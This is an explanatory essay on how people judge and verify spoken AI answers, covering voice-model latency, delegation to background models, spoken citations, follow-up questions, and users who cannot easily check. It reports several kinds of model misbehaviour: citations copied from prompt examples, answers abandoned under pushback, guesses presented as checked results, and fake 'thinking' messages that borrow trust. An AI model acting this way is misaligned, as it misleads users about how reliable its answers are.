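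To choose where the reasoning should start in each training example, the researchers scored how complete the question was after each word. A separate language model estimated how likely the reasoning and answer were, given the words so far. If *D*(*p*) is the difference between the estimate after *p* words and the estimate after the whole question, the completeness score is 1 − *D*(*p*) ÷ *D*(0). The score is 0 before the first word and 1 after the last. In the training examples, the reasoning started when the score passed a threshold such as 0.75 or 0.95.

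The threshold adapts to the question. In "What is the capital of France?", the answer depends on the last word, so the model has to wait for it before reasoning. In "What is the capital of France, is it New York or Paris?", the model can start halfway through. But a model in a live conversation doesn't know which words are coming. If it starts after "When's the last train to York", it may work out tonight's train and then hear "on Sunday". Shih and colleagues found that their model often failed to revise its reasoning when new words arrived. They reduced the problem by training the model on pairs of better and worse responses, and used the same method to shorten its reasoning.

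The table compares the original Moshi, the version that reasons after the question, and a version trained to start early and reason briefly. The delay runs from the end of the question to the start of the reply, and comes from the researchers' counts of steps lasting 80 milliseconds each:

| Test | Original | Reasons after the question | Starts early, reasons briefly | Delay when starting early |
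|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier science | 30.2% | 77.7% | 65.4% | 1.0 seconds |
| Harder science | 21.5% | 59.8% | 46.0% | 1.1 seconds |
| Social situations | 22.8% | 56.1% | 45.3% | 1.0 seconds |
| Everyday physical tasks | 23.8% | 56.9% | 46.0% | 1.5 seconds |
| School maths | 8.7% | 16.1% | 14.7% | 3.9 seconds |

Shih and colleagues report a 70% cut in delay with no loss of accuracy, but this compares the model only before and after its last training step. On the easier science questions, that step cut the delay from 3.9 seconds to 1.0. The model had already lost accuracy before that step because it began reasoning before the question ended. On four of the five tests, the final model scores 11 to 14 percentage points lower than the version that waits for the whole question. It is still about twice as accurate on those four as the original model, which does not reason at all.

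Other researchers have models reason while they speak. Shih and colleagues describe two such systems, STITCH and Mini-Omni-Reasoner, which alternate short stretches of silent reasoning with short stretches of speech. While the listener hears one stretch, the model works on the next. The first words come sooner, but the model may speak too much of its reasoning and take longer to reach a conclusion. It also has to choose its opening words before it has finished reasoning. If it opens with "Yes", it then has to either support that answer or take it back.

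Thinking while listening avoids that problem, because the model commits to nothing aloud until it replies. Developers using GPT-Live can do something similar by starting a search from the partial transcript while the user is still talking. OpenAI advises them to discard the result if the request changes. In the train example, starting the search when the traveller says "York" might save a second or two, and the traveller still wouldn't hear an unchecked answer.

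### What people infer from a fast reply

A fast reply can make an assistant seem sure. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments with 52 to 113 participants each. In the first, participants watched a person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the person or robot seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the robot was no better or faster than the person.

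Participants rated both the robot and the person as more confident when they replied faster, and speed affected ratings of the robot about a quarter more strongly. They also rated the robot as more confident overall, at 54 compared with 46 for the person. The bias towards machines appeared again in a quiz about which of two countries had more people, where the average ratings were 63 for an algorithm and 59 for a person. The bias disappeared when the task was to name the emotion on a face.

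Only three of the seven experiments tested the effect of speed, and fast replies seemed more confident in all three. In the country quiz, an answer's speed significantly affected how confident it seemed, but whether it was right had no significant overall effect. In another experiment, people who disagreed with an adviser about which image contained the pattern changed their choice more often if they thought the adviser was an algorithm.

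The participants watched choices appear on a screen and heard no speech, so the size of the effect may differ for a voice. In an interview quoted in HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, Colombatto notes that people also show confidence through tone of voice and facial expression, which AI systems often lack. GPT-Live has a human-like voice, so its listeners hear both tone and timing.

GPT-Live's steady timing makes hesitation an especially misleading cue. A person who hesitates before giving a date is often unsure of it, but GPT-Live's first sound comes after about 1.1 seconds almost every time. If it answers a question directly, the listener hears the same prompt reply whether the model has good grounds or is guessing. Advanced Voice Mode's delays varied more but were no better a guide to doubt. When Agora dropped 10% of the data the phone was sending, that mode's typical delay grew by more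 than two seconds, an increase unrelated to the model's confidence.

Slowing down can also make an assistant seem more thoughtful. In their own experiment, Tan and colleagues gave 240 people writing or advice tasks to do with a chatbot that started each typed reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. Those who waited two seconds rated the replies as less thoughtful and less useful than the other groups did. Participants tended to interpret a delay as deliberation, although some found the longest waits frustrating or began to doubt the system. This doesn't contradict Colombatto and Fleming, because a reply can seem both confident and careless. Nine seconds of silence would feel much longer on a phone call than in a typed chat.

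Tan told Washington Square News (2026) that a designer who wanted to exaggerate a model's abilities "could just make it slow". A voice product could also exaggerate its abilities by saying that it is thinking carefully when nothing is running. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment in which messages such as "Analyzing your request…" made people trust a system more. Some of that trust is justified when the message is true, but a false message gains it by deceiving users.

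### What OpenAI tested before the launch

The OpenAI system card reports how GPT-Live responds to requests and conversations that could lead to harm. One set of tests used real recordings that users had agreed to share, chosen because the old voice models had handled them badly. Another used synthetic speech to cover rarer cases. OpenAI's testing covered topics including self-harm, violence, sexual content and emotional reliance on the assistant. GPT-Live generally did as well as or better than Advanced Voice Mode. Its score on emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82 in the tests with real recordings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

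The card includes no tests of hallucination (how often the voice states something false or unsupported) or calibration, and it doesn't report how often GPT-Live guesses before a result arrives. OpenAI may have measured these privately, but readers can't tell from the published card whether the voice sounds surer than it should.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran a "silent test" that fed real voice conversations to GPT-Live and discarded the replies, so users heard no difference. InfoQ reports that this revealed delays that synthetic tests had missed. OpenAI could use the same setup to count how often the voice's first words contradict the background model's result, with no risk to users.

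### How far delegation solves the problem

The case for delegation is strong. The voice model no longer has to be the most capable model in the system, so OpenAI can upgrade the background model without building a new voice. The assistant can answer a question about this week's news with a web search instead of relying on training data that ends in 2024. It can also truthfully tell the user that it is checking, which is more honest than an instant guess and more comfortable than a long silence. If the voice model delegated every hard question and made no claims while it waited, it would face little pressure to speak before checking.

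However, the voice model decides which questions to hand over. The system card describes it as less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several tests of intelligence, yet it has to recognise when a question is beyond its ability. OpenAI's template lists the kinds of request to hand over, including any that need "careful reasoning", but a question that needs such reasoning may look simple.

Suppose users ask 100 questions, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard. GPT-Live answers the easy ones itself and gets 97% right. It delegates 30 of the hard ones to a background model, which gets 90% right. It misclassifies the other ten as easy, answers them itself and gets 30% right. That makes about 12 mistakes, seven of them on the ten questions it should have delegated. Those seven wrong answers come quickly, with no "let me check" to warn the listener.

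The pressure for speed also reaches the background model. OpenAI advises developers to use less reasoning effort when that is enough to complete the task reliably, and to measure how soon the user hears the first useful answer. This advice is sensible, but a developer who tests mainly for speed could end up with a background model that also answers too soon.

Even a strong background model with plenty of time may guess. The sample background prompt in OpenAI's delegation guide includes an instruction to ask about an unclear detail "instead of guessing", which would be unnecessary if these models never guessed. A developer has to include that instruction, and the model may not follow it. OpenAI has promised to keep updating the background model, but a newer model may not guess less.

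A delegated guess may be more convincing than an instant one. The traveller hears "I'm checking tonight's trains", waits several seconds and then hears "10:40". If the search found nothing and the background model fell back on the usual timetable, that time still sounds like the result of a check. The voice can prevent this by saying "I couldn't find tonight's times, but it's normally 10:40", but only if the background model reports that the search failed.

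## Sources named aloud and follow-up questions

Someone listening to a spoken answer has no page to reread or link to click. To check the answer, they may have only the name of a source (if the voice gave one), a card or transcript (if there is a screen nearby), and the chance to ask another question. Most research on these ways of checking comes from written chatbots. In those studies, people often noticed sources but seldom opened them, and the people who trusted a chatbot most tended to check its answers by asking it again.

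### How a spoken citation sounds

Here is the earlier answer about cooked rice with its source given in different ways, timed at 150 words a minute:

| Form | What the listener hears | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No source | "Cooked rice keeps for up to four days in the fridge." | 4.4 |
| Publisher first | "According to the national food agency, cooked rice keeps for up to four days in the fridge." | 6.8 |
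| Publisher last | "Cooked rice keeps for up to four days in the fridge. That's from the national food agency." | 6.8 |
| Several sites | "According to several sites, cooked rice keeps for up to four days in the fridge." | 6.0 |
| Link to a phone | "Cooked rice keeps for up to four days in the fridge. I've sent the page to your phone." | 7.2 |
| Card on a screen | The unsourced answer, while a screen shows the agency's name and a link | 4.4 |

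Naming the publisher first lets listeners weigh the claim as they hear it. If the publisher comes last, an interruption can cut it off.

"According to several sites" is the quickest spoken citation to say, but the least useful. Listeners can't tell which sites to check, and the phrase suggests that independent sources agree when the sites may have copied one another, as happened with the coup story that Google Home read out.

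A link gives the listener the whole page, including any warning that the voice left out. It would have helped the girl who asked Alexa for a challenge only if she had opened it before acting on the answer. A card that appears without a spoken mention adds no listening time, but someone across the kitchen may not know it is there.

Designers can save time by not repeating the question. "The national food agency says up to four days, but others say much less" takes 5.6 seconds to say. That is shorter than any of the spoken citations in the table, even though it names the publisher and mentions the disagreement.

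A useful citation for a podcast or other recording would include the episode and a timestamp. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (2026), a paper about fact-checking on audio platforms, points out that audio is not clickable, so a fact-checker has to find the point in the recording where the evidence occurs. "That's about twelve minutes into Tuesday's episode" takes under three seconds to say, although the listener still has to find the episode and play it.

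### What ChatGPT and Alexa+ provide

ChatGPT's voice mode now shows a live transcript in the chat window, along with maps and photos, according to Engadget's *Now you can use ChatGPT Voice without leaving your chat*. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, lists the current models as GPT-Live-1.1 and GPT-Live-1.1 Quip, which can search the web and show some results as visual cards. On the same page, OpenAI advises users to check important information, especially if it depends on the date, time or place.

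The transcript lets people reread an answer, but they can open a source only if the app shows one. When GPT-Live came out in July 2026, Search Engine Journal noted that ChatGPT's text answers had links beside them, and that OpenAI had not explained whether spoken answers would name their sources, show them or leave them out. Developers can also use GPT-Live for telephone calls, where the caller may have no transcript or card.

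Amazon says it designed Alexa+ to base its answers on retrieved information, but a listener also needs to know which publisher a particular answer came from. People can use Alexa+ in a phone app and on a website as well as on a speaker, so Amazon can often show the publisher on a screen. Siri and Gemini Live run mainly on phones, which can also show a source card, but the card is little help while the phone is in a pocket or its owner is driving.

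A source also has to be easy to reach. *REMORA* (2026) describes a voice assistant that helps people recall things from their own recordings. Its designers put the citation next to the answer because they regard evidence that is "three taps away" as no evidence in practice. This is a design judgement rather than a measurement, but experiments with written chatbots suggest that most people won't click even once to check a source.

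### Sources that people see but do not open

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people in the US to research a disputed topic, such as universal health care, with a chatbot and then write a short essay. The chatbot searched the web for every participant, but one group saw no sources. The others saw them in one of four layouts: a list that people had to expand, pop-ups over the citations, a list below each answer, or a sidebar next to the text.

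People moved their pointer over the sources 24 to 27 times on average when the details were always visible, and four or five times when they were not. Some of that difference may be accidental, since a pointer is more likely to cross a large card. People rarely clicked in any layout. The expandable list got the most clicks, averaging 0.85 per person over a conversation of at least four questions.

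The sidebar also shifted people's opinions further towards agreement with the claim they were researching than showing no sources did, regardless of the number of citations. A source may therefore persuade people who never open it. However, this result could be due to chance, because He and Liu tested many combinations of layouts and outcomes.

When an answer had few citations, people who saw the sidebar or the list below the answer felt they had learned less than people who saw no sources. The published estimates imply that this disadvantage disappeared at roughly 25 citations, far more than a spoken answer could include.

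Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links help people reject wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They showed 308 people written answers to eight difficult yes-or-no style questions, such as whether Brazil has more than two-thirds of South America's population. Half the answers were wrong, half came with three links, and half came with a paragraph of supporting detail.

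| Answer shown | Agreed with it when right | Agreed with it when wrong | Wanted to ask more when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 65.3% |
| With links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 47.1% |
| With supporting detail | 78.2% | 82.8% | 27.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 25.6% |

Links made people agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones, while supporting detail increased agreement with both. A source is therefore a better use of a few spoken seconds than an explanation. But links also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, which is a drawback when a listener has no other way to check it.

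Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, people who opened at least one link were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had links but opened none. Participants chose whether to open links, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

Neither experiment used speech, and listeners can't click a spoken source name. Hearing the name may still help them discount a weak publisher, as it did in the Yoursearch experiments. In those experiments, spoken answers did not lose credibility when they named no source.

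In real written conversations, chatbots often appeal to an authority without providing a link. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Among answers that made a checkable claim and received a relevant reply, their software found mentions of research, experts or reports in 31.9% and a web address in 1.33%. In a small manual check, about a third of the matches for such mentions were false alarms. After adjusting for these, appeals to authority still outnumber web addresses by about 16 to 1. The saved conversations may lack some links that users saw on screen.

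### Citations that do not match the evidence

Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *OmniTrace* that asking a language model where its answer came from, as a voice assistant could do, can be unreliable when the evidence is a recording. They gave three open models questions about short audio clips and asked them to cite, in writing, the seconds that supported each sentence of the answer.

Qwen2.5-Omni cited a valid part of the clip in only 38% of its responses, compared with 82% when the evidence was a document. Of its 120 audio responses that contained a time span, 32 repeated the example time span from the instructions. Someone who heard "that's at 12 to 15 seconds" would have no reason to suspect that the model had copied the numbers from its prompt.

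Yan and colleagues then tested whether the model had relied on the parts it cited. They replaced those seconds with silence and measured how much less probable the model's own answer became. If the probability hardly changes, the answer did not depend much on that part of the recording. They also silenced an equal amount of audio chosen by OmniTrace, a method that adds up the weight the model gives each second while it writes. For Qwen2.5-Omni, silencing OmniTrace's choices had 3.1 times the effect of silencing the cited parts.

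The other two models, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen3-Omni, cited sources more often, and their audio citations had about 65% and 84% of the effect of OmniTrace's choices. So the citations had some value, but their quality depended on the model. Having to cite parts of a video also lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on video questions from 72.3% to 55.3%.

These models took audio as input but answered in text, and they cited moments in a clip, not web pages. For answers based on a web search, the application can take the publisher's name from the record of pages the search returned, so the model does not have to generate it. This prevents invented sources, but someone still has to check that the page supports the claim.

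### Who checked a chatbot's answers

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied what people do when they can check an answer in any way they like. The 199 participants each answered six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 displayed its answer, with links, next to each question. Three of the six chatbot answers each participant saw were wrong. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button that opened a Google search, or consult anything else, including other chatbots. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

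Participants answered questions on which websites disagree, such as when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The right answer was 2009, when France did so. The wrong answer was 2000, when Estonia passed a law on internet access that did not describe it as a basic human right.

Whether people checked answers depended mostly on habit, as 82 people visited ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 did so for none. People were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, so the errors were evidently not obvious. Those who wanted to check usually ran their own search, and the chatbot's links made up only about 1% of the ordinary pages people visited.

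People's existing trust in chatbots had the clearest influence on how they checked answers. Those with more trust were more likely to ask the same chatbot follow-up questions and less likely to look elsewhere. "I kind of blindly trust it," one participant wrote about ChatGPT. People also visited more ordinary web pages when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot.

The table shows how each kind of check related to accuracy. The odds are for people who used it more than average, by one standard deviation:

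| Check | People who never used it | Odds of a right answer, all questions | When the chatbot was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further messages to the same chatbot | 59.7% | 22% higher | No significant link |
| Other AI tools and search summaries | 59.3% | 22% higher | No significant link |
| Other web pages | 31.7% | No significant link | No significant link |

Yazan and colleagues suggest verifying answers with other AI tools, but the results in the last column weaken that advice. Checking matters most when the chatbot is wrong, and none of the checks had a statistically significant link with accuracy in those cases. Using other AI tools was clearly linked with accuracy only when the chatbot was right, perhaps because a second tool's agreement reassured people who might have rejected a correct answer.

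People who used other AI tools may also differ from those who did not. Participants who generally consulted more of these tools were more accurate, but they did no better on questions where they consulted more than usual. If the tools themselves had improved accuracy, it should have risen on those questions.

The accuracy of the chatbot's first answer mattered far more than any check participants made. When that answer was right, participants' odds of being right were almost eight times as high. When it was wrong, participants who knew more about chatbots did better, although they did not check more often. They may have been better at judging what they found.

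Ordinary web pages probably did badly because the researchers had chosen questions with misleading search results. For a question such as when a pharmacy closes on Sunday, the pharmacy's own website would be enough to answer it. The sample also leaves out anyone unwilling to install a tracking extension, a requirement that deterred most of the people who started the survey.

Half the participants had a warm version of the chatbot, which opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They agreed with its wrong answers more often than the other half did, though only seven people mentioned the chatbot's manner when asked what had made them trust or doubt it. The experiment was entirely in text. A friendly voice might have a similar effect, and listeners would have fewer ways to check its answers.

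### How people question answers in real conversations

In experiments, researchers ask people to find the right answer, which may make them more careful than usual. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, people questioned 28.7% of the answers that made a checkable claim and got a relevant reply. Biswas and Lin separate checking, such as "What is your source?", from challenging, in which the user says the answer is wrong or proposes another. A language model sorted the replies, and a human reviewer agreed with 89% of its "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" ones.

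The 28.7% figure leaves out answers that nobody replied to, and the records do not show whether anyone opened a link or searched elsewhere, so it is not the share of all answers that people verify. The records come from written conversations that users chose to share or release, and may not represent what people say to a smart speaker.

As in the experiment, some users checked much more than others. In a tenth of the longer conversations, people questioned about 71% or more of the answers. These conversations were more common when the user started by asking for technical help (14.0%) than for help with writing (5.2%), probably because code that doesn't run makes an error obvious.

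The probability of checking an answer, relative to accepting it, was only about 10% higher when the answer contained a hedge such as "may be". In the experiment with Copilot's medical answers, first-person hedges had a larger effect on how often people searched the internet. Those searches would not appear in the records, so the two results are compatible.

People questioned the next answer 39% of the time after sending a checking message, compared with 18% after accepting an answer. Much of this gap reflects differences between conversations, but it also suggests that one reply often fails to settle people's doubts. Biswas and Lin put "Are you sure?" and "What is your source?" in the same category, although the replies to these questions differ greatly in their value as evidence.

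### What "Are you sure?" can tell a listener

Suppose a listener thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right and asks "Are you sure?" The assistant reaffirms 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 such answers, it reaffirms on average 66.5 of the 70 right ones and 24 of the 30 wrong ones. The chance that a reaffirmed answer is right is therefore 66.5 / (66.5 + 24), or about 73%, which is about three percentage points higher than before the listener asked.

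An independent source that confirms the same share of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones is much more useful. It would confirm 66.5 right answers and three wrong ones, which raises the chance to about 96%. What matters is how much more often a reply occurs after a right answer than after a wrong one. These invented figures show how that changes the result:

| What happens next | After a right answer | After a wrong answer | Chance of being right, starting from 70% |
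|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant reaffirms its answer | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| The assistant withdraws its answer | 5% | 20% | 37% |
| A site that copies the same sources agrees | 95% | 60% | 79% |
| An independent source agrees | 95% | 10% | 96% |

The assistant reaffirms many wrong answers because it usually replies from the same knowledge that produced the mistake. A cheerful "Yes, absolutely!" may sound like new evidence even if the assistant hasn't looked anything up.

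In the table, a withdrawal is a useful warning only because the assistant rarely withdraws a right answer. Real models may withdraw right answers more often. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which language models often changed their answers when users challenged them, reworded the question or simply asked it again. If "I think you're wrong" makes an assistant abandon 50% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, a withdrawal lowers the chance that the original answer was right only from 70% to 66%. A listener who switches to the new answer may give up a correct one.

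Follow-up questions can also raise users' confidence without improving accuracy. In a smaller study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then repeat the tasks using follow-up prompts such as "Explain why your answer may be wrong". Participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and one reason they gave for the rise was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

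### Questions that bring in new evidence

A better question is one that the assistant would find harder to answer well if it were wrong. These examples use the questions from Yazan and colleagues' experiment:

| Question | What it could reveal | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| "Which page says that?" | The internet-access answer of 2000 comes from a page about an Estonian law, not about human rights | The assistant names a page it did not use |
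| "What date is that from?" | The country with the most forest per person was Suriname during the experiment, but Guyana soon overtook it | An old figure appears on a recently updated page |
| "What's the strongest reason that could be wrong?" | The Estonian law did not call internet access a basic human right | The assistant invents a weak objection to a right answer |

Asking for a source has the most evidence behind it. In the first part of Kim and colleagues' smaller study, ChatGPT gave sources in 17 of 48 tasks, and in 30 after participants saw example prompts that asked for them. Across both parts, participants corrected a wrong answer from ChatGPT 11 times, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources. In one task that depended on the number of squares on a Go board, ChatGPT used the wrong board size, and a participant who had accepted its answer found the mistake by reading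 the sources.

However, the advantage came from reading the source, and a listener hears only its name. Asking "Read me the sentence that says so" would bring the listener closer to the evidence, provided the assistant reads from the page instead of paraphrasing from memory. If the sentence is about something else, the listener can reject the answer without opening the source.

The questions about dates and counterarguments have less direct support. The smaller study included requests for reasons an answer might be wrong, but it was too small to compare different prompts, and nobody spoke to the chatbot. These questions may still help because they ask for a detail the first answer left out, such as the year of a figure or the exact wording of a law. If the assistant gives a serious objection, the listener has something specific to look up.

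Listeners can also ask the assistant to search again. OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 did much better than the previous voice mode on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, so asking it to look something up is more useful than it used to be. Repeating the question "What time is the last train tonight?" is safer than asking "It's 10:40, isn't it?", because the second question gives the assistant an answer to agree with.

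Leaving the source for a follow-up question would save time overall. Naming the food agency first adds 2.4 seconds for every listener. Asking "Who says so?", waiting one second and hearing the reply takes about four seconds, but only for the people who ask. If 29% of listeners asked, roughly the share of answers that people questioned in Biswas and Lin's records, the follow-up would add an average of just over one second per listener.

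But the people who most need to know the source may not ask. Yazan and colleagues' participants were no more likely to check wrong answers than correct ones, and those who trusted chatbots most were the least likely to look elsewhere. An assistant should therefore name its source straight away when it gives a medicine dose, though it can reasonably wait to be asked when it names the singer of a song.

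## Listeners who have no other way to check

Most ways of checking a spoken answer need a screen, a free hand or the ability to read. People who read little can't use a transcript or a web page, and blind people can't look at an object to see whether an app has described it correctly. Drivers and cooks could check an answer later, but not when they hear it. Farmers who read little are in the hardest position because many of them also have nobody else to ask.

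### A farmer's question, step by step

Governments employ extension workers to visit farmers and advise them, but there are too few of these workers. *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang’ombe and colleagues, 2024) reports that each extension worker in Kenya serves between 1,000 and 5,000 farmers. Since 2023, the AIEP Initiative has helped five groups build AI advisers that farmers in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar can reach by telephone, WhatsApp or an app.

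Collis, Kinyua and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, follow a typical question through such a system. A woman in Embu County, Kenya, rings up and asks in Swahili when to plant her beans:

1. Speech recognition writes out her question in Swahili.
2. Translation software turns it into English.
3. A program recognises that the question concerns beans and depends on the weather, and fetches a forecast.
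4. A language model finds planting advice in a library of farming documents and combines it with the forecast to write an answer in English.
5. Translation software turns the answer into Swahili.
6. Text-to-speech software reads it aloud, five to eight seconds after she asked.

Most of the groups collected from a few dozen to more than 100 sources for the library, many of them manuals from research institutes. The search leaves a record, so staff can later trace a bad answer to the document behind it, but the farmer hears only the answer.

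A small error in transcription or translation can change the whole answer. Some Hindi speakers pronounce "mushroom" as "mushraum", which one system transcribed as "machchharon". The translation software turned that into "mosquitoes", so the system searched for the wrong thing. Two of the best translation programs sometimes translated a word for paddy rice as "money".

A mushroom grower will probably notice if an answer is about mosquitoes, but an answer about a similar problem is harder to catch. Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues describe a question about late blight in coffee that their system answered with facts about bacterial blight. A farmer who can't read can't use a label or heading to tell that the advice is for another disease.

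Speech-to-speech models could remove some of these steps, but they may not be ready. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025) found that systems that chain speech recognition to a language model clearly outperformed them in six Indian languages. Models do worst in several African language families, in both speech and text, according to *mSTEB* (2025).

### How well Farmer.Chat hears and answers

Farmer.Chat, one of the five AIEP services, belongs to the non-profit Digital Green. It had about 15,000 users in four countries in 2024 and has since passed one million, according to Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users*. Sharma's *FarmerChat App By Digital Green India* (2026) reports that the service supports 15 languages.

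Three Digital Green employees tested how well speech recognition works for these users. Chandrashekar, Singh and Pedapudi (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts*, ran 10,934 real voice questions through up to ten systems. They then had GPT-4o judge whether the leading system's transcripts would still lead to the right advice:

| Language | Recordings | Lowest word error rate | Transcripts too inaccurate for the right advice |
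|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4,626 | 16.2% | 36.6% |
| Telugu | 4,075 | 33.2% | 27.0% |
| Odia | 2,233 | 35.1% | 50.2% |

Telugu had twice the error rate of Hindi but more usable transcripts, perhaps because the questions were shorter. Nobody compared GPT-4o's judgements with those of human experts, so the last column is a rough guide. It still suggests that a farmer who asks aloud often gets advice on a different question. In Hindi, for example, some systems transcribed "gehun" (wheat) as "gaon" (village).

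Other people talking nearby were the most common problem in the recordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate in Hindi fell from 53.5% to 18.5% when the researchers kept only the main speaker's words. But these bystanders might also hear the answer and recognise that it is wrong.

The language models seem to be a smaller problem. Agronomists working for the AIEP Initiative rated several models' written answers to English farming questions and gave every model high marks, with no significant differences between them. But the right answer often depends on details missing from the question, such as what grew in the field last year. Krishi Sathi, the Hindi and English voice adviser in *Intent Aware Context Retrieval for Multi-Turn Agricultural Question Answering* (2025), asks for such details before it answers.

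In 2024, Farmer.Chat left about a quarter of questions unanswered, two-thirds of them because its library lacked the information. Most of the others had nothing to do with farming, and the rest concerned crops it did not cover. When the library lacks the information, giving no answer is more honest than guessing, but it doesn't help the farmer. Some users asked Digital Green for guaranteed responses. A company could meet that demand by adding documents, as Digital Green does, or by letting the model guess.

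When Farmer.Chat did answer, nearly 80% of its responses stayed close to the documents it had found, about 10% did so partly, and about 10% strayed from them. A language model did this scoring too. At the time, the service ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so newer models may do better.

### What farmers do with the advice

For its *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025), the research company 60 Decibels interviewed 450 Kenyan users by telephone in July and August 2025. Of those asked, 82% called the advice very trustworthy, 70% had applied some of it in the past month, and 87% said they could not easily find a good alternative.

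However, 51% of these users had attended university or a similar institution, and only 1% had no schooling. When asked which features were most useful, 80% named text search and 19% named voice search. The survey is good evidence that educated farmers like the service, but it provides little evidence about people who can't read. An earlier survey of more than 800 users across the AIEP services also included many educated people. A third of the farmers in that survey said the information was not easy to understand, and those with less education were more likely to say so.

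60 Decibels also tested whether farmers had done what Farmer.Chat advised. Its interviewers reminded users of a recent question and asked what they had done about it, without seeing the app's reply. Analysts then compared 282 of these actions with the original advice:

- 39% matched it completely.
- 41% matched it partly.
- 20% did not match it at all.

One farmer bought pesticides after the app had recommended rearing black soldier flies. Cost or local supply may explain some of the mismatches, but others may come from misunderstanding or forgetting. Most of these users preferred text, so they could usually reread the advice. Farmers who only hear advice would probably do worse.

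Advice also spreads by word of mouth. In the month before the interview, 79% of users had passed some on, and about a third of those had told more than ten people. If the first farmer forgets a caveat, the others won't hear it. A more natural voice may add to the risk. IFPRI's *Generative AI-powered voice technology in agricultural advisory services* describes a new voice agent in India whose answers sounded robotic to the farmers who tried it, even when they were correct. Its developers retrained it on recordings of scientists talking to farmers. The retraining probably makes good advice easier to follow, but it would make bad advice sound just as natural.

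### Checks that need no reading

Some farmers check advice by trying it. Lead farmers, who are experienced and each pass on advice to 15 to 30 others, told Digital Green's researchers that they came to trust Farmer.Chat after testing its advice on their own land. One shared it only "once I found that whatever advice had been given for me was working". A small trial is a good way to test a fertiliser, but a wrong pesticide dose could poison the person spraying, and a planting date can be tested only once a season.

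Farmers can also ask at a farm supply shop. One man told 60 Decibels that he confirmed recommendations with the "agrovet", the dealer there. Dealers can read the label on a bottle, but they also earn money by selling the product.

A rough calculation shows that referrals would quickly overwhelm extension workers, the obvious experts to ask. Farmer.Chat's published totals for Kenya in 2024 come to about 26 questions per user. If one extension worker serves 1,000 farmers who each ask that many questions in a year, and the assistant refers 5% of them, the worker gets 1,300 extra questions, or about five per working day. If the assistant refers every question it can't answer, about 25%, the worker gets 26 a day. A lead farmer with 20 farmers would get only one question a fortnight at the 5% rate, but may not know the answer either.

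Digital Green relies on extension workers and others to pass advice on, so a farmer may be with someone who can read the text on the screen. It also introduces people to the app in women's self-help groups and farmers' organisations, according to CGAP's *Beyond Chat*. Voice notes help people who can't read, but many women in particular have little experience with apps, and a group gives them someone to ask.

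Software can do a little of the checking. *FormBharo* (2026) describes a telephone agent that enrols low-income mothers in a maternal care programme in rural India. A language model picks out the caller's details, then separate fixed rules validate them. Such rules can reject an impossible date of birth but not a plausible wrong one. In older telephone services, callers preferred pressing keys to using poor speech recognition. A voice assistant could likewise have people key in a critical number, since many who can't read a sentence can recognise the digits on a phone.

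### How blind people check AI descriptions

Blind people have had years of practice at checking software they can't see. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 blind and low-vision people in the US about phone apps that read printed text or describe what the camera sees. The interviews took place in autumn 2023. All 26 people used Microsoft's Seeing AI, and seven used Be My AI, which ran on GPT-4. They had several ways of catching mistakes:

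| Way of checking | Example | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the app where the answer is known | Be My AI listed brands that a familiar bar did not sell | Does not check answers about new places |
| Touch or sound | An app suggested ice pops, but the package felt like corn on the cob | Can't reveal a colour or a printed date |
| Asking a sighted person | A colleague confirmed that the staff room had a vending machine | Needs someone nearby, and someone trusted if the matter is private |
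| Using a second app | One app described a clock and another a hat | Does not show which app is right |

Listeners can doubt a correct answer. The participant had never come across a vending machine in a staff room and suspected an error, but the app was right.

Participants avoided relying on the apps for tasks where mistakes were likely and hard to detect, such as checking clothes for stains. They could often correct familiar errors without help. One explained that text recognition tends to read "dot com" as "dot corn", which is easy to spot. Plausible errors are more dangerous. For example, Seeing AI read the due date "10/01" on one person's paperwork as 1 October, when the correct date was 10 January. If the app had read out "ten, slash, zero one", the listener could have noticed that the date was ambiguous.

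The participants disagreed about confidence ratings. Some thought a low rating would save time because they could ignore the result, but others did not want to listen to anything extra while they worked. Many also wanted a way to tell the app it was wrong and correct it.

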